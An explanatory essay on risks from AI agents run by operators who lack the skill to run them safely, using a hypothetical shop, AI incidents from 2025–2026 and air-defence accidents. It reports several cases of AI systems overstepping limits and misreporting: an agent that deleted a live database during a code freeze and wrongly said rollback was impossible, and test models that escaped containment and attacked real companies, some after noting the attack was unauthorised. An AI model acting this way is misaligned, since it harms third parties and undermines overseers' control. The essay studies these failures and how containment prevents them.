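# Limiting harm when powerful AI reaches operators who cannot use it safely

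## What is an unprepared operator, and how does this risk differ from misuse?

An unprepared operator is a person or organisation that runs a powerful system, means no harm with it, and lacks the skill to run it safely. Arms suppliers have known this problem for decades, because a government can sell an ally an air defence missile much faster than the ally can train crews who know when not to fire it. The problem is newer in artificial intelligence (AI). A chatbot that only answers questions does damage when somebody acts on a bad answer. Companies now also sell AI agents, which are models that pursue a goal set by a person and take actions themselves, such as running code, sending email or changing files. An agent's mistake has already taken effect by the time anyone reads about it.

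The operator is whoever sets the system up and runs it. In *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the nearest term is "deployer", which excludes people who use AI privately, while "operator" also includes manufacturers, importers and distributors. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), defines competence in *What is competence?* as training, skills, experience and knowledge, together with the ability to apply them to do a task safely. For a missile battery or an AI agent, that ability means setting the system up correctly, supervising it, noticing when it fails, and then stopping it and repairing the damage.

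### Competence in a twelve-person shop

A hypothetical bicycle-parts shop has twelve staff and one database of every customer's name, address and order history. The owner buys an AI agent to answer support email, correct addresses and issue refunds. In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from five countries published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The advice is for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, but the shop's agent has the same weaknesses as a bank's.

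During setup, the quickest way to connect the agent is to give it the owner's password, which gives it access to everything. The agencies instead recommend least privilege, meaning the narrowest access that the task needs. For the shop, that might be an account that can read orders and change the address of the customer who has just written in, but cannot delete anything. In one of the agencies' scenarios, which is close to the shop's case, an organisation lets an agent handle customer support tickets, connects another company's scheduling tool without checking what access it has, and grants broad permissions once, at start-up. An attacker breaks into the tool, the agent keeps relying on the old permissions, and the attacker moves across to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

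Suppose the agent proposes to merge 1,400 duplicate customer records. The agencies' advice on supervision is that a person should approve any action where a mistake would do serious harm, and that people rather than the agent should decide which actions those are. The shop can comply by having a shop assistant click "approve", but this will catch mistakes only if the assistant can tell whether the records are duplicates and has time to look. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, warns of "automation bias", the tendency to trust an AI system's output without enough scrutiny.

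After a wrong merge, the website stays up and the agent reports success, so the first sign of trouble is a customer in Leeds asking why her brake pads went to Cardiff. To notice sooner, somebody at the shop would have to compare the agent's reports with the database's own logs, which nobody there has ever opened. The agencies recommend this comparison, but they admit that agent logs are often long, repetitive and hard to get useful information from.

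Then somebody has to stop the agent. Closing the chat window may leave a scheduled job running, so the owner needs to know how to revoke the agent's access. To repair the damage, the owner also needs a backup from before the merge and a way to restore it without losing the week's genuine orders. Some actions cannot be undone. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an AI assistant that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list and could not reverse it.

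These skills can partly substitute for one another. An agent that cannot merge or delete records needs far less watching, so whoever sets it up, whether the shop or someone else, can greatly reduce the other skills the operator needs. The competence an operator needs also depends on what the agent can do. The HSE makes a similar point about jobs, noting that an office worker does not need a construction worker's safety knowledge. The shop's owner may be competent to run an agent that drafts replies for a human to send, but become unprepared overnight if a software update lets the agent change the database.

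Expertise in AI does not guarantee that an operator is prepared. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment the company believed was isolated and got into another firm's systems. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) attributes the episode to human failures of containment, not to machines "going rogue".

### The malicious, the careless and the unprepared

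*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) sorts operators by intent. A malicious operator deploys an agent to cause harm. A benign operator does not seek the harm, regardless of how severe it is or who is responsible for it. One of the paper's benign cases is a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's servers with requests.

"Benign" covers both operators who are careless and operators who don't know what precautions exist. Suppose the bicycle shop employs a technician who knows how to create a restricted account but skips it because it would take an afternoon. Now suppose nobody at the shop knows restricted accounts exist. The error and the damage are the same, but different things would have prevented them. The threat of a fine, or a pointed question from an insurer, would probably have persuaded the technician to create one. An owner without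 a technician could worry about the same threat and still not know what to change.

Running a machine you don't understand is sometimes careless, since an owner who knows that the job is beyond the firm can hire help or do without the agent. But people often don't know what they don't know, and a judgement about their state of mind is a poor guide. AI safety researchers had a similar argument about developers in the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on LessWrong. Evan R. Murphy suggested replacing "accident" with "gross negligence" or "recklessness". Rob Bensinger answered that a researcher who hears about recklessness will look inward, find nothing that feels reckless, and conclude that the warning is for someone else. Shop owners who heard the same warning would also conclude that it wasn't meant for them.

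A better test is whether the operator could have run the system safely with the staff and money it has. Many could not. The agencies' guidance contains more than a hundred recommended practices, about sixty of them in the parts meant for vendors and operators. One of the sixty is requiring fresh cryptographic proof of identity before every privileged action. Limited resources also influenced European law, where the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) softened a duty on firms to ensure that their staff understand AI, partly because of the burden on smaller companies.

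Screening for bad intent identifies malicious operators, but it doesn't separate prepared operators from unprepared ones. In a table of remedies, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists customer checks (who is buying, and what for), disruption of malicious use, stronger security and several others against intentional harm. Against unintentional harm it lists only two, better accountability and analysis of what caused past failures. Accountability may deter the careless in advance, but neither remedy gives unprepared operators any skill before their first serious error. The bicycle shop passes every customer check with truthful answers, and an instruction to merge duplicate records looks the same to the supplier whether or not the records are duplicates.

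Tests of dangerous capabilities miss the shop for a related reason. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares an actor's expertise, money, materials and access to the rungs of a ladder. An AI model adds rungs, and the evaluator measures how much closer they bring a particular actor to a particular harm. A novice starts low, so the same model may worry the evaluator much less in a novice's hands than in a state's. The ranking reverses for accidents, because the lack of expertise that makes it harder for a would-be attacker to cause a catastrophe makes an honest operator more likely to cause one.

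The two risks overlap because attackers can hijack agents that other people operate, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes. A badly configured agent with its owner's password is a good target, so if honest operators were more competent, there would be fewer opportunities for misuse.

### How capability reaches operators

Most operators rent access to a model that stays on the supplier's computers, and send it requests. Chocron and colleagues call this hosted access the default way to deploy a capable agent, because it spares the operator the cost and engineering of running a model. It also leaves the supplier with a good deal of control. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the supplier can monitor use, limit its rate, detect anomalies, update safeguards, revoke access, or withdraw the model altogether. The supplier logs the text that goes into and out of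 the model, but it cannot inspect the shop's database to see what the merge did.

Other developers publish their models' weights, the numerical parameters that make a model work, for anyone to download, and they permanently lose control of each downloaded copy. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states that running one of the largest open models still takes substantial computing power and expertise, and infers that misuse at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors. The bicycle shop can get around this barrier because companies such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI host open models for paying customers. Renting an open model this way takes no more skill than using a closed one, and the hosting company, rather than the developer, can cut off the shop's access.

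Agents also arrive inside other products. The consultancy Gartner, which Chocron and colleagues cite, projected that 40% of business applications would contain task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from under 5% in 2025. This route may matter most for unprepared operators, since a firm can start operating an agent by accepting an update to its accounting software, without anyone there deciding to adopt one.

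The remaining ways for powerful AI to reach unprepared operators are theft and copying. Thieves might take a model, for instance by hijacking the agents that AI companies use internally. Other developers can also reproduce a capability legally, though more slowly, as it gets cheaper, which *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) calls the access effect. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) gives an early example. The computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. A restriction on any fixed level of capability therefore has to cover more small actors over time.

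### A rough model of the harm

A simple formula helps to show what is at stake in these routes. It is an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented.

*Expected harm per year = number of operators × yearly chance that an operator makes a serious error × harm per error*

The EU AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The formula adds a head count.

| Operators | Yearly chance of a serious error | Errors per year | Harm per error | Expected harm per year |
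|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, vetted | 1% | 0.5 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| 50,000 | 5% | 2,500 | $10,000 | $25 million |
| 50,000, with half the error rate | 2.5% | 1,250 | $10,000 | $12.5 million |
| 50,000, with half the error rate and good backups | 2.5% | 1,250 | $1,000 | $1.25 million |

The large group makes 5,000 times as many errors as the small one because it has 1,000 times as many operators and their lower skill makes them err 5 times as often. Even a very successful training programme that halved their error rate would leave 1,250 errors a year. To bring 50,000 operators down to the vetted group's one error every two years through skill alone, their error rate would have to fall to 0.001%, a thousandth of the vetted operators' rate.

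Total harm falls if there are fewer operators, if each makes fewer errors, or if each error does less harm. Arms suppliers have four tools that affect these three factors.

Export controls limit how many operators can get a powerful AI system. They require a government licence before a good, software or know-how can go to foreign recipients. In June 2026 the United States applied them to two of the AI company Anthropic's models, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. A licence determines who receives the item but doesn't make the recipient any more skilled.

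In end-use monitoring, officials of the supplier state check after delivery that the recipient still has the arms, stores and uses them as agreed, and has not passed them on to someone else (diversion). This mainly keeps the arms from reaching additional operators, though an inspector might also notice poor handling.

Crew training aims to reduce operator errors. The supplier or the recipient's own forces teach crews to operate the weapon and drill them in responding when it behaves unexpectedly. The training's value depends on whether crews still remember it in a real emergency.

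Built-in locks are safeguards in the machine itself. The best-known is the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. This approach is attractive here because it doesn't rely on the crew's judgement, but it wouldn't stop an unprepared operator who, like the bicycle shop's owner, is authorised to use the system. A lock that helped the shop would have to block mistakes by authorised users, for example by refusing any bulk deletion until a fresh backup exists.

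The formula omits benefits, so cutting the number of operators from 50,000 to 50 appears to have no downside, even though the other 49,950 lose whatever the agent was doing for them. It also treats all operators as alike, with the same error rate, although one firm may run a single agent and another hundreds.

Its worst omission is errors that many operators make at once because they share a faulty default. If the 50,000 operators err independently, the yearly total stays close to 2,500, falling within about 100 of that in nineteen years out of twenty. Suppose instead that they all accept the same factory setting, which has a 5% chance each year of failing everywhere. The average is still 2,500 errors a year, but most years have none and about one in twenty has 50,000. The harm per error would also rise above $10,000 in such a year, because there are only so many technicians to restore the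 backups.

It is uncertain how likely this is for AI. *How are AI agents used?* (March 2026) described such structural risks as mostly theoretical, but noted that agents' actions tend to be more correlated than those of the people they replace. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) raises the possibility that a weakness in one AI defender's preferred settings could expose many targets at once, and suggests telling AI systems to vary what they do. Buying from different suppliers may help less than hoped. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two highly capable models from different companies erred together more than two weak models from the same company did. This evidence comes from trading, not databases, but it counts against assuming that 50,000 operators will make mistakes independently.

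One supplier can also correct a shared default for everyone. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that, by default, agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. That setting would help the bicycle shop more than most of the other advice, provided that the person who receives the referral can tell a duplicate from a customer.

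## What harm have unprepared AI operators caused so far?

The best-documented accidents of 2025 and 2026 did less lasting damage than the headlines suggested, and few involved a firm like the bicycle shop. A deleted database was restored within days. A data exposure inside Meta lasted less than two hours. AI models under test broke into real companies' systems and took some data. The one enormous loss, $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, was a theft in which the thieves used one of the company's own AI tools. Small firms have presumably had accidents too, but they seldom publish incident reports.

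### Two accidents with office agents

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building a web app on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes and runs the code. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing. After nine days, the agent deleted the app's live database of executive contacts, according to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a University of Alicante blog post. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback to an earlier version wouldn't work, but Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data manually.

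The freeze existed only as an instruction to the agent, which could still write to the live database. The usual precaution is to have a developer, human or AI, work on a copy. Lemkin could have insisted on one, but Replit gave the agent access to the live data by default. Within days its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the platform would separate the two automatically, so one supplier corrected a bad default for all its customers. Replit also had backups that a user could restore with one click, according to NDTV, but Lemkin had relied on the agent, which was wrong about whether recovery was possible.

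Much of the press coverage focused on the agent's confession. Tom's Hardware quoted its statement that it had "destroyed months of work" and reported that it rated the incident 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophes. The confession was about as unreliable as the agent's advice on rollbacks, since Lemkin had been working with the agent for only nine days and got the data back.

Bonifield (2026) reported for The Verge that an engineer at Meta asked an AI agent to analyse a question on an internal company forum, and the agent posted a reply there by itself. The advice was wrong, and it led to an error that let Meta employees see company and user data without authorisation for almost two hours. Meta said "no user data was mishandled". Requiring the engineer to approve each post would have helped only if the engineer had spotted the mistake. Requiring a second person to review any change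 that widens access to data would probably have caught the error, whether the bad advice came from an agent or a colleague.

### The Binance theft

The attack on Binance took five months, according to the company's incident report, summarised in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). In June 2026 an engineer on the exchange's wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September they drew a second engineer into a fake job interview with a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used his computer and an internal AI tool to take over the systems of two wallet developers, and nine days later they emptied the wallets.

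By 3 November various parties had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, leaving about $3.45 billion missing. Binance promised to cover its customers' losses. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*), and North Korea denied it.

It is debatable how much of the Binance hack belongs in a record of AI accidents. In *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, Landymore (2026) blamed employees who let AI write their software. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, disagreed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026). He thought the use of the victim's own AI tool was new, but said the poisoned software, the fake recruiter, the reused credentials and an over-broad permission had not required a model.

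The timeline supports Segal's view. The attackers used the AI tool in one step of a long operation, and they were patient enough that they might well have reached the two developers another way. It would therefore be a mistake to count $6.3 billion as the cost of running AI badly. Binance's narrower error as an operator was to have an AI tool that an intruder on one engineer's computer could use against other engineers. Tighter limits on what the tool could do for any one employee would have made that step harder. Segal advises running outsiders' code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the engineer deletes afterwards, and promising employees in advance that they won't be punished for reporting malware they picked up while job-hunting.

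### Laboratory tests that reached real companies

Before releasing a model, AI developers test how well it can hack. In a typical exercise, called capture the flag, the model receives a fictional scenario and has to find a piece of secret information on another machine. The developers switch off some safeguards for these tests to measure everything the model can do. Safety then depends on keeping the model inside the test, which four of the largest developers failed to do in 2026.

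Two of the companies published detailed accounts: Anthropic in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and OpenAI in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Google confirmed its cases after press reports (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", an outside testing company (CNN, quoted in Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*).

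| Developer | When | Fault in the set-up | What the models reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From January 2026 | Irregular's tests had live internet access by mistake | Several organisations' systems, including a live database |
| Google | May 2026 | Irregular's tests had live internet access by mistake | Three companies' systems |
| Meta | Disclosed August 2026 | Irregular's test had live internet access by mistake | One company's systems |
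| OpenAI | July 2026 | Supposedly isolated machines shared a server that could reach the internet | OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |

Irregular had built simulated company networks for the models to attack. Anthropic's prompts told its models that they had no internet access, which was untrue because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. One fictional target also shared its name with a real website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the company normally checks for such overlaps but missed this little-known site. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran in the roughly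 one hour it was available. Anthropic reached two of the three victims in July, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic says the missing precautions included checking before each test whether the machines could reach the internet and watching the logs as the test ran. It also thinks a prompt stating which systems were off limits would probably have kept the models away from the internet. Irregular says the typical turnaround for a round of testing is 48 to 72 hours, which can't leave much time for checks. It also points out that attacks fill the logs of a hacking test, so an ordinary alarm goes off at almost everything.

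OpenAI had a better barrier. Its test machines had no direct internet connection, but they got software packages from an internal server that did. From May, agents in training runs left one another messages on this server and then found ways to reach the internet through it. One OpenAI team saw some of this in late May. The managers who dealt with a server outage in early July did not know about the messages, so they had the server rebuilt and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents were online again, and by 12 July they controlled large parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July.

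The agents obtained what OpenAI describes as limited private data, and OpenAI's customers lost nothing. Stopping the tests in May until somebody had explained the strange messages would probably have prevented the break-in. That requires a team that sees something odd to tell the people who can halt the work, but it takes no advanced security engineering.

### Operator failure or model misbehaviour?

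Anthropic initially described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, putting most of the blame on the test rather than on the models' conduct. The prompts had said there was no internet, so a model could arguably treat everything it found as part of the exercise. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos took a similar view in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* (2026). He had already called OpenAI's case more of a containment story than an attacker story. US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) likewise focused on the people in charge when she questioned Meta, asking about containment, detection and who had authorised weaker safeguards.

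In September Anthropic published a longer assessment, which added a fourth incident and withdrew the earlier interpretation. Its researchers had rerun the models from chosen points in the logs, editing the evidence to see whether the models' actions changed. When the edited evidence showed more clearly that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same outputs without the preceding events were much more likely to recognise them as real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, and judged the behaviour misaligned.

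The other models had different faults. Opus 4.7 identified the company as real but treated it as a permitted target almost without question. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An unreleased research model stopped unprompted once it identified where it was. In July, Anthropic counted this as grounds for cautious optimism, but the model usually kept attacking in the reruns, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

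Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a further incident, in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions during a test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for the test, and the incident is hard to attribute to a wrongly connected cable or a misleading prompt.

Both interpretations can be right, because either a sealed test or a more careful model would have prevented most of these break-ins. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its own incidents. But the model's share of the fault matters to an unprepared operator. A laboratory can eventually learn to seal its tests, while the bicycle shop relies on its agent to stop when something looks wrong, because nobody there would notice the problem.

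Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody tells the model to attack anything. The safeguards in its released products would also have helped, although the filter that screens its coding agent's unsupervised actions would have blocked only two of the three main incidents. In a simulated repeat of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do to a real company.

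### Is the main problem deployment and containment?

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a substantial share of the near-term cyber risk from AI comes from how people deploy and contain models, rather than from the models' capabilities. They reason that an AI system pursues the objective it receives without any representation of what its operator meant, so it will take any open route, including ones the operator never thought of. The operator has to close those routes, and any organisation can practise this without owning a frontier model. They conclude that regulators pay too much attention to the terms of public release. OpenAI's failure happened in an internal test, where rules on public release would not have applied.

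The office accidents fit this argument well. Neither required a particularly capable model, and a separate database would have protected Lemkin's contacts however capable the agent was. The Irregular cases fit too. Anthropic says its models got in with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, and Irregular says most frontier models would have found the site with the shared name easy to exploit. The Binance case fits partly, because tighter permissions would have slowed the thieves.

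OpenAI's case is the weakest example of an unprepared operator. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported that configuration errors made the incidents at Meta and Anthropic possible, whereas an OpenAI agent exploited a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI's isolation was inadequate, but the company had more security expertise than almost any of its customers, and its models still found flaws that its staff did not know about. Capability and containment are hard to separate here, because a barrier that holds one model may not hold the next. Irregular says that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents of this kind today, but that this may stop being true as models improve.

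OpenAI's later findings also weaken one of Woodward and Rogoyski's premises. The two wrote, based on the company's July disclosure, that the models did what they had been instructed to do. OpenAI's August account describes agents that noted in their reasoning that an attack on Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised, then went ahead with it. Many agents already had the secret they had been asked to find, but carried on for days because they wrongly believed that the scoring system also checked how they had found it.

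The argument is also hard to test on past cases for a more general reason. Almost any accident looks like a containment failure in hindsight, because an agent that can't reach anything can't damage anything. A laboratory can still learn something from a hacking test on a sealed network, but the bicycle shop's agent is useless unless it can reach the customer database. For the shop, containment means narrow permissions and a recent backup, which leave some room for mistakes inside the permitted area.

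Even so, the argument holds for this kind of operator. In the office accidents, the precautions were cheap and old, and operators did not need to understand how the model worked to use them. Woodward and Rogoyski are too optimistic in suggesting that any organisation can practise containment. Lemkin was an experienced software investor, but the supplier had to make a change to separate the databases.

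### Why nobody knows the error rate

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had the staff and money to run their tests safely, so they were not unprepared. Neither was Binance, which said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korea-linked threats in 2026. These companies were careless, unlucky or facing something new. Lemkin is the most like the bicycle shop's owner, but one case is very little evidence about small firms.

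Incident databases don't provide a reliable count of these accidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects news reports of AI incidents and adds AI-generated summaries. The test failure at Meta appears there at least three times. *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) states that no damage occurred. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) records altered systems and harm to property. *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) combines Meta's case with those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Another entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), lists the loss of Lemkin's data as permanent, although Lemkin got the data back. Adding up the entries would count some accidents several times and put some in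 the wrong category.

People who know the facts can also disagree on the count. Anthropic had four incidents, Google had three, and Meta and OpenAI had one each, for a total of at least nine. Irregular says the disclosures after Anthropic's first all concern the same underlying issue and are not materially separate incidents. Its way of counting has some merit for someone deciding what to fix, since one faulty test accounts for several of the nine, but each break-in is a separate incident for its victim.

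The announcement dates are also a poor guide to when the accidents happened. The announcements cluster between July and September 2026, but Anthropic's earliest known case dates from January and Google's from May. Anthropic started looking on 23 July because OpenAI had made its disclosure two days earlier. Its first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a group of transcripts that included the January case. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Since a company with complete logs and a strong reason to look can overlook a break-in for seven months, a firm that has never checked its logs could miss one indefinitely.

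Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Irregular reports a similar rate of fewer than one in 10,000 for its advanced simulations. These rates don't transfer to other operators, because the models were instructed to hack something, lacked their normal safeguards, and in many runs may have had no internet connection to misuse. The rates are also per run, and one operator may start many runs. At 100 runs a day, an operator with Anthropic's rate would have its first harmful run after about eight months on average.

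A researcher can't estimate how often ordinary operators make serious errors without knowing how many operators there are and what share of their errors becomes public. Suppose the news reports ten serious errors in a year among 50,000 small firms. If one error in ten is reported, there were 100 errors, a yearly rate of 0.2%, but if one in a thousand is reported, there were 10,000, a rate of 20%.

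News coverage also favours dramatic accidents. Lemkin had a public following, and the agent's confession made a good story. A customer in Leeds whose brake pads went to Cardiff would complain to the shop, not to a newspaper. The people who know most about an accident often have reasons to keep quiet, as Segal observed of the engineer who would have to admit to job-hunting. A shop owner who has lost customer records has similar reasons. Accidents are therefore probably more common than the news suggests, and typically less serious.

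Scanning the internet for agents that anyone can reach avoids part of this problem, because a scan can find a badly configured agent even if its owner doesn't know anything is wrong. A scan can count these exposed agents, but not how many of them outsiders have accessed. It would also miss the bicycle shop's agent, which is behind a password and has permission to merge every record in the database.

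## What happened when air defence crews misjudged what they were shooting at?

Investigators know far more about air defence accidents than about accidents with office software. When a missile crew shoots down an airliner, several governments want an explanation, and investigators can sometimes time the crew's decisions to within a few seconds. Like the shop assistant who must approve 1,400 merged customer records, the crew must decide quickly from what is on a screen and cannot easily undo a mistake.

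### Flight PS752 and the message that went unanswered

Around 02:00 on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that American troops used, in retaliation for the American killing of General Qassem Soleimani five days earlier. Iran expected the Americans to strike back, so its Revolutionary Guards stationed mobile missile launchers around Tehran. One was a Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle that carries its own radars and short-range missiles. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts 2021), a study of automation in air defence, reports that Iran had bought 29 of them in 2005. At 06:12 Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 took off from Tehran's main international airport, and less than three minutes later the Tor's operator fired at it, killing all 176 people on board.

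The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran described the sequence of events in its *PS752 Accident Investigation Factual Report* (2020) and in a final report in March 2021. The times below are from these reports, converted to Tehran time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 04:54 | The crew moves the launcher about 100 metres |
| 05:54 | Air defence coordinators receive the airliner's request to start its engines, and approve it |
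| 06:07 | The launcher goes from standby to operation |
| 06:12 | Flight PS752 takes off |
| 06:13:56 | The operator detects a target |
| 06:14:21 | He reports it to the coordination centre, but the message does not get through |
| 06:14:41 | He fires the first missile |
| 06:14:59 | The missile explodes near the airliner |
| 06:15:11 | He fires a second missile |

The first error was that the radar system was misaligned with north. A radar on a vehicle measures a target's position relative to the vehicle, so the system needs the vehicle's heading to display a compass bearing. If the crew turns the vehicle without realigning the system, every target on the screen shifts by the same angle. Iran's first report gave the error as 107 degrees, and its final report gave it as 105. The airliner was south-east of the launcher, at a bearing of 143 degrees, but the operator saw it at 250 degrees, roughly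 south-west, the direction an attack from Iraq would have come from.

He tried to report the target, but the message failed. He then classified the target as a threat and fired without approval, although under the rules, operators had to hold their fire if they couldn't reach the coordination centre. Iran's investigators say that the aircraft would have survived if any one of these four errors had not occurred.

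The last error would have been the easiest to prevent, because the operator only had to hold fire. Even with a misaligned radar and a dead connection, obeying the rule against firing without the centre's approval would have saved the aircraft. But the rule was only an instruction, like Jason Lemkin's code freeze, and the launcher could fire without that approval. Early accounts gave the operator about ten seconds to decide. According to Iran's later timings, he fired 45 seconds after detecting the target and spent 20 of those seconds waiting for a reply.

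Of these failures, the undelivered message probably mattered most. In *Misaligned Iranian air defence system shot down Ukrainian airliner*, Binnie pointed out that the coordination centre might have recognised the alignment error if the report had arrived, since it had cleared the same flight shortly before. The airliner was also broadcasting its identity, and ground stations received the signals normally. Somebody in Iran's air defence organisation therefore knew what the aircraft was, even though the missile operator did not.

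### The operator or his commanders?

Iran's final report attributes the disaster to the operator's errors and treats the rest of the military as outside the investigation's scope. Canada, which lost 55 citizens, asked a team of its own officials to examine the evidence, including classified intelligence. The Government of Canada published their findings as *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752*.

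The Canadian team accepted much of Iran's account of the sequence of events. It thought a misalignment was likely, agreed that the operator probably mistook the airliner for a hostile target, and knew of nothing that contradicted the claim that he fired without approval. It found no evidence that anyone had planned the attack. But it disagreed with Iran about why one operator's mistakes were enough to destroy an airliner, and blamed his commanders.

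Nine flights had left the airport that morning before PS752, four of them after the launcher moved. The Canadian chapter *Command and Control Failures* argues that the operator would have had to ask his superiors about those flights too. The superiors should have known where every airliner was, so they should have noticed that he was seeing aircraft in the wrong part of the sky. They could then have ordered him to stop until somebody fixed the problem.

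This argument depends on whether his radar was on. Iran says the launcher was on standby from 04:54 to 06:07, and the four flights left between 05:00 and 05:39. PS752 should have left at 05:15 but was delayed because it was overweight and ground staff had to leave some baggage behind. If Iran is right about the standby period, PS752 was the first departure the operator saw on the misaligned display, and his commanders had no earlier conversations to learn from.

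The Canadians find this hard to believe, because Iran's own generals described a force at its highest alert that night. They also doubt that the move caused the error. Experts they consulted for the chapter *Operator Action #1* said that a launcher that drives 100 metres under its own power doesn't normally need realignment, but one that arrives on a trailer might. In that case the display could have been wrong since around midnight. These doubts are reasonable, but the team inferred the earlier conversations from Iran's stated procedures and published no record of any, though it may have had intelligence it couldn't publish. FlightGlobal noted that Iran didn't indicate whether the unit had detected the earlier flights.

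The commanders were at fault in either version. If the radar was on, they missed several chances to notice the error. If it was off for more than an hour, they let the unit start operating in the path of departing airliners without checking its display against any known aircraft.

The operator had also been primed to expect an attack. The commander of the Guards' aerospace force, General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, said the air defence network had told this unit and others several times that cruise missiles were on the way. No Iranian account shows that the network also told the unit which airliners to expect. Iranian officials blamed the failed message on jamming or an overloaded system. The Canadians found no evidence of jamming and thought overload was more likely, either because the network lacked capacity or because the people receiving messages had too much to deal with.

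The operator may still have been at fault. The Canadian team believes that a properly trained user of a Tor-M1 in good condition can tell a large airliner from a cruise missile. But Iran has published almost nothing about how it trained the operator, so nobody outside the country can say whether he was incompetent, badly taught or frightened. Iran's own investigators had already written in July 2020 that it is unwise to look no further than the individual, because removing the people responsible leaves in place whatever led them into the error, and others will then repeat it.

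### How Iran arrived at "low" risk

Iran's military had considered the danger beforehand. AeroInside's *UIA B738 at Tehran on Jan 8th 2020, lost height after departure* (2021) reproduces long extracts from the final report, in which planners distinguish between mistaking an airliner for an enemy and hitting one by accident while shooting at something else. They judged that flights near the Iraqi border were in serious danger and began to clear those routes. They rated the risk of misidentification as low for departures from Tehran's international airport, where their one precaution was to have air defence coordinators approve each flight before it started its engines.

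A calculation with made-up numbers shows how a planner could reach that rating in good faith. Suppose that each of the four errors happens one time in twenty, independently of the others. All four then happen together once in 160,000 times. Now suppose that the country expects an attack, and crews are moving launchers in the dark, the radio network is overloaded and operators are waiting for missiles. If each error now happens half the time, all four happen together once in 16 times. The planner treated the precautions as independent, but the alert weakens all of them at once, much as a shared factory setting can make 50,000 AI agents fail in the same week.

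Closing the airspace would have been a much more dependable precaution, because it works even if the launcher crew makes a mistake. In the formula for expected harm, it leaves the chance of an error unchanged but reduces the harm per error, as a good backup does for the bicycle shop. Iran planned to stop all flights if an air attack came, so airliners were exposed to Iranian air defences in the meantime. Iran issued no warning for the area around Tehran. The American aviation regulator barred US airlines from Tehran's airspace at 03:40, citing the danger of misidentification, but Ukraine wasn't on the distribution list.

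### Flight MH17 and the launcher that worked alone

Iranian planners already had the recent example of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17. On 17 July 2014, a Buk missile destroyed the airliner over eastern Ukraine, where government forces were fighting Russian-backed separatists. All 298 people on board died.

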